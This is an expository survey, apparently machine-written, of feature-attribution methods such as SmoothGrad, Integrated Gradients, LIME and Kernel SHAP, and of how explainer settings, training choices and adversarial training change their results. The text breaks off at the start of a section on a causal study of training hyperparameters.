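# How Training Hyperparameters and Model Robustness Affect Feature-Attribution Explanations

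## Feature attributions, the settings behind them, and how change is measured

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts are pixels for an image classifier, words for a model that reads text, and table columns, such as income or savings, for a model that rates loan applications. Scores for pixels usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Feature attributions belong to the field of explainable AI, which developed because deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees compute their outputs in too many steps for anyone to follow. Attributions can reveal flaws that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The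 attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but happened to occur almost only in the atheism posts.

An attribution is also the output of a computation, though, and that computation has settings of its own. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write it as a function of three things:

$$a = A(f, x, H)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $x$ is the input, and $a$ holds one score per feature. $A$ is the explainer, the function that computes the scores, and $H$ is the set of explainer hyperparameters, such as the number of samples, the patch size, or the random seed. For some explainers, $H$ is empty.

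The model $f$ has a history too. Training produces it from data under a set of training hyperparameters, which someone fixes beforehand: the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights), the learning rate (the size of each update), weight decay (a pull towards small weights), the number of epochs (passes through the data). A training seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. With $\eta$ for the training hyperparameters and $s$ for the seed, the full expression is

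$$a = A(f_{\eta,s},\, x,\, H)$$

and a change in any symbol on the right can change the scores on the left. Someone who sees only the heatmap sees none of those symbols.

### Eight common explainers

The simplest explainer for a neural network is the input gradient. A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the derivative of that score with respect to the input,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

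gives one number per feature: how fast the score would move if that feature changed by a tiny amount. It has two well-known weaknesses. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ the gradient is $w$ whatever the input, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out, so it cannot show what matters in one particular image. It is also blind to anything beyond the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output.

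SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that gradient heatmaps of images look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

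Integrated Gradients deals with the flat-region problem. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (often a black image), and it adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, this equals 1, the whole rise in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. With a black image as baseline, however, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and so scores zero, even if it belongs to the black dog that the classifier recognised.

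*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the layers of a convolutional network, a type of image network that turns the picture into stacks of smaller maps, each responding to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map $A^k$ in one layer to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The heatmap is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. This heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some standard networks, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

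The remaining explainers change the input and measure the effect, rather than relying on the gradient of a single unaltered input. The simplest method is occlusion with a sliding patch. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output $f$ at each position. The score at position $i$ is the drop $f(x) - f(\bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the image $x$ with the square at $i$. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel patch that moves three pixels at a time gives a map of 66 by 66 scores.

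Meaningful Perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's own method, searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification. It optimises a mask $m$ with values between 0 (blur this pixel) and 1 (leave it alone):

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The first term penalises blurring too much, and the second is the class score of the blurred image $\Phi(x;m)$. The method also penalises ragged masks and shifts the image at random by a few pixels at each step, because the search otherwise tends to find odd patterns that lower the class score without hiding the object.

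LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the newsgroup example, explains one prediction of a model $f$ by fitting a linear model $g$ around it. It switches words, or patches of similar pixels called superpixels, on and off at random, runs $f$ on each altered input $z$, and fits $g$ by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$. Here $z'$ is the on-off pattern, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as $z$ gets further from the original input $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

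SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the $d$ features, $F$ is the set of all of them, and $v(S)$ is the expected model output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Each feature receives its average added value over all orders in which the features could join:

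$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so implementations commonly fill the gaps with values from a background set of other cases. An exact calculation with 20 features needs 524,288 subsets for each feature, so Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, samples subsets and solves a weighted regression. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use 100 background cases and at most 1,024 subsets, which they regard as a realistic computational budget.

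Most of these explainers come with several settings, and half of them draw random numbers.

| Explainer | Explainer hyperparameters | Published values | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | none | | no |
| Grad-CAM | which layer | last convolutional layer | no |
| SmoothGrad | noise level, number of samples, seed | 10–20% of the pixel range, 50 samples | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline, number of steps | black image, 20–300 steps | no, if the baseline is fixed |
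| Sliding patch | patch size, stride, fill colour | grey fill | no |
| Meaningful Perturbation | blur radius, iterations, learning rate, penalty weights, starting mask, seed | radius 10, 300 iterations | yes |
| LIME | number of samples, kernel width, superpixels, features kept, seed | 5,000 samples | yes |
| Kernel SHAP | background set, number of subsets, seed | 100 cases, up to 1,024 subsets | yes |

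A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues suggests that none of the eight methods is the single correct one that the rest approximate. Take $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Both answers are exact and sum to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the general point that every such method must define what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or which neighbourhood counts as local. Even within SHAP, filling in absent features with unrelated background values and filling them in with values that fit the known features agree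 in general only when the features are independent. Some explainer hyperparameters therefore help define the question being asked.

### Adversarial training

One training choice has such a large effect on attributions that it needs its own definition. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with a change too small for a person to notice that nevertheless flips the classification. Adversarial training teaches the network on such inputs. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, which measures how wrong an output is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training solves

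$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization searches for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss the most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual method is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues proposed. It takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves $\delta$ back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

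For example, the supplement to *SAM* reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, was adversarially trained with $\epsilon = 3$ in Euclidean norm and seven inner steps of size 0.5. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly moves each by less than 0.008. The resulting network is a robust model, meaning that its outputs resist small worst-case changes, but it is less accurate on unaltered images as a result. In the notation above, $\epsilon$ and the choice of norm are further entries in $\eta$.

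### Two sources of variation

Explainer-induced variation is the difference between two attributions for the same input, such as a loan application, when the model is fixed and only $H$ changes from $A(f,x,H)$ to $A(f,x,H')$. Model-induced variation is the difference between $A(f_{\eta,s},x,H)$ and $A(f_{\eta',s'},x,H)$, where the model is retrained and the explainer stays the same. A refit is a model trained again on the same task with a new seed, a resample of the data or a changed setting. Rerunning a whole pipeline and comparing the results mixes the two kinds of variation. Hwang and colleagues separate them by using one seed for training and another for the explainer, then varying one while holding the other fixed.

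The separation is harder in practice than in theory. In their Kernel SHAP runs, the seed setting did not fully control which subsets the software sampled, so they do not attribute all the explainer-induced variation to the choice of background cases.

Model-induced variation can reflect real differences between models. Two refits may reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, and a good explainer *should* then return different scores. Explainer-induced variation can't reflect such differences, because there is only one model. It can come from sampling noise when the seed changes, which more samples will generally reduce. It can also come from a new baseline or a new type of background set, which changes what the explainer is estimating, so more samples won't make the scores agree.

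Stability is how little an attribution changes when one factor varies, whether the input, an explainer setting, a training setting or a seed. A claim that an explanation is stable is not very informative unless it specifies which factor varied. Stability is separate from faithfulness, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define as the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's decision process. An explainer that returned the same heatmap for every model and image would be perfectly stable but useless, because the heatmap would not depend on the model or the image.

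Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than stability, which requires only two attributions and a way to compare them, because the true attribution is unknown. A common substitute is the deletion test, which blanks out pixels in order of their scores and checks how quickly the class probability falls. The insertion test instead adds the pixels back to an empty image. Both tests use images unlike any in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

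### Measures of change

The choice of comparison matters more than one might expect. Four families of measure recur in the literature.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two score vectors, $\lVert a-b\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$. Spearman rank correlation throws away the sizes and compares the order. If $r_i$ is the difference between the ranks of feature $i$ in the two lists, and there are no ties,

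$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With 20 features, the correlation between two random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a value of 0.2 is not evidence of agreement. An image heatmap has tens of thousands of pixels, most of which may have scores near zero, and changes in their order count as much as changes in the order of pixels on the object.

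The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from image processing and compares two heatmaps as pictures. Within a small window it computes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

from the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the scores, with small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ to avoid division by zero. The final value is the average over all windows, and 1 means identical maps. SSIM has no fixed chance level. Two windows that are both blank score a perfect 1, so two mostly empty heatmaps can look similar whatever they highlight. Bansal and colleagues report SSIM next to Spearman correlation and a third measure, which tallies the directions of edges in each map (a histogram of gradients, or HOG) and correlates the tallies.

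For tables with named columns, most people look only at the top of the list. Top-k agreement is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two attributions have in common, usually ranked by absolute value. Jaccard distance uses the same sets but divides by everything that either list contains:

$$D_J = 1 - \frac{|T_k \cap T_k'|}{|T_k \cup T_k'|}$$

where $T_k$ and $T_k'$ are the two top-k sets. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for disjoint ones, and it is a harsher scale than it looks: two top-5 lists that share three features have an agreement of 0.6 and a Jaccard distance of 0.57. Neither measure registers a change of order within the top k.

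An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two runs of an explainer score four features of a loan application:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Second run | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Every score has moved by 0.02, so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.02^2} = 0.04$, about a tenth of the length of either vector. This small distance suggests a stable explanation, even though a bank that gives applicants its two main reasons would name income and debt after the first run, and savings and credit history after the second. Top-2 agreement is 0, Jaccard distance is 1, and the Spearman correlation is −0.6. The Euclidean distance can also be large when the ranking is unchanged. Doubling every score of the first run keeps the same ranking but gives a vector 0.39 from the original, nearly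 ten times as far. Bansal and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute score before comparing, for most explainers, which removes differences in scale but not the change in ranking between the two runs.

Overlap needs a chance level before it means anything. If both top-k lists are random draws from $d$ features, each feature in the first list has a probability of $k/d$ of being in the second, so on average the lists share

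$$k \times \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}$$

features. For top-5 lists from 20 features that is 25/20, or 1.25 features, an agreement of 0.25. The average Jaccard distance is about 0.85. Two such lists share at least one feature four times out of five and share three or more about 7% of the time. The level depends heavily on the size of the table: top-3 lists from eight features agree on 37.5% by luck, while the top 1,000 pixels of a 224-by-224 image agree on about 2%. An overlap of 40% would be unremarkable in the first case and striking in the second.

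Pure chance is a weak baseline, however, for comparing two runs that explain the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter baseline for rankings, the Mallows model. It draws two random rankings around one shared order, and a ranking's probability is multiplied by a constant $q$ for each pair of features whose order is reversed. They use the average distance between the two rankings as the reference, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

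For Euclidean distance, they distributed a fixed total attribution randomly across the features, with most of it going to a top group. Their central settings, which are ten features, a total of 0.4 and an average of 70% of that total on the top three, give a reference distance of about 0.15. They chose the settings to match the scale of attributions and variation they had observed, so the reference distances serve as a basis for comparison and have no significance level.

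## How the explanation method's own settings change the result

Two attributions for the same trained model and input can differ. Part of the difference may be sampling error, which more random draws reduce. The rest comes from settings such as the size or colour of the patch that covers part of an image. These settings change the quantity the explainer estimates, which statisticians call the estimand.

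### Sampling error and changes of estimand

SmoothGrad has settings of both kinds. Its heatmap averages the gradients at $N$ noisy copies of the image. If the gradient for one pixel varies across independent copies with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N M_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N^2}\cdot N s^2 = \frac{s^2}{N}$$

and the typical error is $s/\sqrt N$. Going from 50 to 800 samples multiplies $N$ by 16, so it cuts the error fourfold. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a version for the whole map at once. If the gradient is never longer than $G$ and there are $d$ features, a number of samples proportional to $(G/\varepsilon)^2\ln(d/\delta)$ brings the map within $\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. In their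 experiments far fewer samples were enough.

The limit, however, depends on the noise level $\sigma$. Agarwal and colleagues show that with unlimited samples the score of feature $i$ equals $\mathrm{cov}(f(a), a_i)/\sigma^2$, where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. The flat-region example $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose gradient is 1 below $x=1$ and 0 above, makes the effect easy to compute. At $x=2$, SmoothGrad therefore estimates the probability that the noise carries the input below 1:

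| Noise level $\sigma$ | Score with unlimited samples | Typical error, 50 samples | Typical error, 800 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.065 | 0.016 |

Taking more samples makes the difference between the results for $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=2$ clearer. With 50 samples, someone might attribute the difference to noise, but with 800 it is unmistakable.

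The sliding-patch method has no random draws, so there is no sample size to increase. Its explanations can still change with patch size, because a 17-pixel square produces a different altered image from a 29-pixel square. Averaging over patch sizes would only define another quantity to estimate.

LIME's number of superpixels determines which regions receive scores, and increasing it also makes those scores harder to estimate. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's scores for an image converge to a fixed limit as the number of altered images grows. The number sufficient to get within $\varepsilon$ of that limit rises with $1/\varepsilon^2$, as for SmoothGrad, but also with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. By this bound, going from 50 superpixels to 150 would take more than 2,000 times as many samples. This is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide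 to the number needed in practice, but more superpixels do require more samples.

Meaningful Perturbation doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its blur radius changes the estimand because it defines what removing a region means. But the seed sets the starting mask for a search, and searches with different starting masks may not reach the same result, even with more iterations. Bansal and colleagues tracked the mask for one photograph of a couch on an ordinary network. It looked steady at step 209, noisy at 289, steady again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449, so the usual 300 iterations would have stopped the search at an arbitrary point.

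### Changing one setting at a time

That example comes from the first systematic study of explainer hyperparameters, by Bansal and colleagues. They used four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper network), and an adversarially trained version of each. They selected 1,735 of the 50,000 validation images, all of which the four networks classify correctly. They studied seven explainers: the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the sliding patch, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. The first two have no settings. For the main sensitivity tests, they made a reference heatmap for each image, changed only one of the explainer's settings, and measured how similar the new heatmap was to the reference.

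The two robust networks gave steadier heatmaps in many of these tests. For the two ordinary networks, the average structural similarity (SSIM) was as follows, with the lowest value for any single image in the last column:

| Setting changed | Reference | Alternatives | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Worst image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad samples | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
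| Patch width, small change | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Patch width, large change | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| LIME seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The lowest averages come from changing LIME's random seed, which is an arbitrary number. A new seed changes which superpixels LIME hides but not their outlines, and the three similarity measures give different results for how much the heatmap changes. The correlation between edge directions stayed high, so LIME would look stable by that measure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it stayed high because the superpixel outlines put the same edges into every heatmap.

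SmoothGrad's modest scores are partly explained by the 50-sample reference used in every comparison. Its error is four times that of the 800-sample heatmap, so most of the difference between those two must come from the reference. The test is therefore more useful for judging whether 50 samples are enough for an ordinary network than for judging what happens between, say, 500 and 800. Changing the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 also altered the maps considerably, and sample size doesn't explain that change.

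Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of patch size on images where the right answer is obvious. They placed a tennis ball, either 19 or 84 pixels wide, on an otherwise blank image 224 pixels wide, and ran the sliding patch at five widths from 5 to 53 pixels. For the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because each hid too little of the ball to lower the classifier's confidence. For the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was much bigger than the ball. This is unavoidable because a patch of width $p$ touches a ball of width $w$ at $w+p-1$ positions along each axis, so a 53-pixel patch can produce a highlighted square 71 pixels wide for the 19-pixel ball. Choosing the right patch size therefore requires knowing the size of the object the classifier relies on, which is often what people run the explainer to find out.

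Changing the patch width by a single pixel can lead to a different conclusion about where the object is, even when the heatmaps look alike. When Bansal and colleagues changed the width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, the heatmaps stayed almost the same, with an average similarity above 0.9. But localisation error, which measures how badly a heatmap locates the main object compared with human labels, varied more. Its average standard deviation across the three widths was 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet-50, about a quarter of the mean error in both cases. The paper's main text gives about 10% of the mean, which doesn't match its own detailed figures.

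### Why dataset averages hide the problem

Papers that compare explainers usually report one accuracy score averaged over many images. Bansal and colleagues found that some changes in individual heatmaps barely affect these averages. In their clearest example, they averaged LIME's insertion-test score over all 1,735 images at each setting. Changing the number of superpixels moved this average 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed.

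The seed affects individual images' scores much more than the dataset average. For ResNet-50, changing the seed moved a single image's Insertion score by 0.042 on average (one standard deviation), around a mean of 0.72. These changes are independent across images, raising some scores and lowering others, so averaging over 1,735 images shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42. The dataset average should therefore move by only about 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels, however, shifts many images' scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the effect.

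For a single image, the shared shift is roughly three times the size of a typical seed effect (130.5 divided by 42). The seed therefore still matters to a doctor looking at one scan, though it mostly doesn't matter to a researcher ranking explainers on a benchmark, where its effect averages out across images. Meaningful Perturbation shows the same pattern. Its number of iterations moves the dataset average 74 times as much as the seed does, and its blur radius moves it 16.6 times as much.

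### Regions and replacement values

Later studies looked more closely at the settings that change what the method estimates. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tried many combinations of the steps in a perturbation method for images. The way the method divides the image into regions had a large effect on their quality measure, while the formula that turns output changes into scores, which most papers concentrate on, had little effect.

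Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how the division into regions affects LIME's stability. They explained a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types, reran LIME with new random samples, and computed the Spearman correlation between runs. The average correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, both standard superpixel algorithms. It was 0.93 when the regions were the text boxes found by character-recognition software, and 0.98 with a plain grid of 16 squares. Fewer regions mean fewer scores to estimate from the same samples, and the correlation fell as the grid became finer, reaching 0.62 for the finest. Using more samples raised the correlation in every case.

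Telnoff and colleagues also found that the choice of regions can hide a shortcut. Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals their type, and networks learn to rely on the code instead of the rest of the page. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code appeared among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the paper around it. More samples could have stabilized the scores from SLIC-based LIME but would not have solved this problem, because no region isolated the code.

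The explanation also depends on the shape and size of the covered region and on what fills it. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied one network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They covered regions with superpixels or with squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, and filled them in five ways, from a constant value to the original pixels in shuffled order. Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch of dry land with the lowest value in the image makes it look like water. The score then reflects both the removal of land and the addition of apparent water. Larger patches also gave larger scores because they change more of the image. A square 128 pixels wide has 256 times the area of one 8 pixels wide. For the three random fills, Schlegel and Hänsch repeated the sampling and averaged the maps to reduce sampling error, but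 different choices of patch and fill could still produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Integrated Gradients also requires choosing a baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports faithfulness scores on 500 ImageNet images, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. A variant called GIG scored much higher than Integrated Gradients with the all-zero baseline (0.254) but slightly lower with the blurred one (0.288). Which method scores better therefore depends on the baseline, which many papers leave at its default.

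Faithfulness scores are unreliable here because computing them usually involves removing pixels too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explainers under the Insertion and Deletion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. When Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions by adding random noise, their network labelled the noisy regions as water whatever had been there, so they had to design a different deletion test. Bansal and colleagues used an all-zero image in their Insertion and Deletion tests, and another fill might have changed the sizes of the effects.

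### Rerunning SHAP on the same prediction

For tables of data, the most detailed evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues. One of their cases is a loan applicant from the German Credit dataset, whom a neural network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on this prediction, each time with 100 newly drawn background cases:

| Feature | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
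|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

In this extreme case, the applicant could receive entirely different main reasons depending on the run. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

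The full study covers four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. Hwang and colleagues' dual-seed protocol varies the training seed and the explainer seed separately, with five runs for each, giving ten pairs of runs per test case. For the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background cases, the last column below gives the share of pairs whose top three features differed when only the explainer seed changed.

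| Dataset | Rows | Features | Source that generally dominates | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | model | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | model | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | explainer | 24% |

On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did, though not for every model. On the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed it more. This may be because models trained on little data differ more from one another. The last column fits this explanation, since explainer-induced variation is no greater on ACS Income than on the small datasets, so the models there must have differed less. Hwang and colleagues don't claim that size is the cause, as there are only two datasets of each size and they also differ in many other ways.

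*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with the same pattern as the small datasets, but a larger difference between the effect of Kernel SHAP's own noise and that of retraining. Of 435 feature pairs, the noise made the order of 11% unstable with 50 background cases and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

The top-ranked feature differed in 43% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, rankings also sometimes varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

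### Why Euclidean distance missed it

The same reruns differed little when measured by Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues counted how many pairs differed by more than the lowest of their randomised reference levels, and the share rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Their explanation is that many features have similar scores, so small shifts can reorder them while barely changing the distance.

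The contrast between 0% and 49% is also partly due to the reference levels. With ten features, the formula gives a lowest Euclidean reference of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between an explanation from 100 random cases and one from the full training data was between 0.006 and 0.010, so hardly any pair could exceed the reference. The reference level for top-three sets, by contrast, is very easy to exceed. Replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the reference level, so any change in the top three counts as an exceedance. The 49% is best read as how often the top-three list changed, which is still a serious problem for anyone who has to give an applicant three reasons.

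### How much of this is sampling error?

Much of the variation in SHAP explanations shrinks as background cases are added, as sampling error should. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, where Hwang and colleagues could use the whole training set as background, the share fell to zero. Using more background cases takes considerable computing time, however. Even with only 100, one run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

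On German Credit, even with the whole training set as the background, between 9% and 13% of pairs had different top-three features for the neural networks. Kernel SHAP has a second source of randomness, the choice of which feature subsets to evaluate. The budget covered all 256 subsets of eight features and all 1,024 subsets of ten, but German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, of which the software evaluated at most 1,024. Because the seed setting did not control this choice, the explainer-induced figure for German Credit mixes variation from the subsets with variation from the background.

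Whether the background changes between runs probably also explains why some other results are much more stable. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained 120 predictions of a random forest on census data several times each. Between runs, the median Spearman correlation was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel attributes the variation between Kernel SHAP runs to the sampling of feature subsets, and each run evaluated 1,500 subsets of only 12 features against 40 background cases.

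In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases and checked how far down the feature ranking the score distributions stayed clearly separate. SHAP gave practically identical scores every time on two of the four datasets, including one about diabetes, and was generally steadier than LIME on the other two. Both explainers used the same background data. If that background also stayed the same across the 50 runs, the result measures how consistently SHAP scores features for one background, whereas the dual-seed study also measures how much the choice of background matters. The two studies also used different models, which may contribute to the difference in their results.

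### Steadier backgrounds with a different target

SHAP explanations vary little between runs when K-Means is used to select the background data, because the clusters hardly change. The algorithm groups the training data into 100 clusters of similar cases and uses one central case from each, weighted by cluster size. However, Hwang and colleagues found that many K-Means explanations were further from those computed with the full training data than explanations based on randomly chosen cases were. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance was three to eight times as large. For decision trees, 89% of K-Means explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

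This happens because a model's output for a typical case need not equal its average output over the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains two applicants with incomes of 20,000 and 40,000, and the model outputs 1 for incomes above 35,000 and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5, but the output for the average income of 30,000 is 0. SHAP's scores depend on such averages, so using K-Means changes the quantity SHAP estimates. The decision-tree figures are the clearest evidence for this, because for some neural networks the K-Means and full-data runs didn't reproduce quite the same model output, so part of the distance may have another cause.

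Other ways of choosing the background avoid this drift but lose most of the gain in stability. One recent method, Compress Then Explain, selects 100 cases to match the whole training set as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 43% to 32%, but on German Credit and Diabetes it did slightly worse than random selection.

One can tell whether a new setting has changed the estimand by comparing its effect with the variation between ordinary reruns. Patel made this comparison after rounding every age in the explainer's data to the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins, while keeping the random forest fixed. For Kernel SHAP, this is mathematically the same as explaining a person with a rounded age against a background with rounded ages. Kernel SHAP's score for age moved 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns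 across the six versions of the rounding. LIME's score for age also moved in all six versions, but it moved more than it did between reruns on the original ages in only two.

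## A causal study of training hyperparameters in 30,000 networks

A new training setting produces a different model, which can change the prediction as well as the attribution. A different optimiser, for instance, might alter a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a cat, the heatmap for that photograph, or both. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) measured both changes to find out how closely explanations follow predictions. They used tools from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. They conclude that the relationship is far from ideal for the four explainers they tested, and furthest from ideal in the more accurate networks.

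### Treatment effects on predictions and heatmaps

A drug trial compares outcomes with and without a treatment. Karimi and colleagues treat a training hyperparameter as the drug and an image as the patient. Suppose the hyperparameter has two possible values, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, such as two optimisers. The image $x$ then has two possible predictions and two possible explanations:

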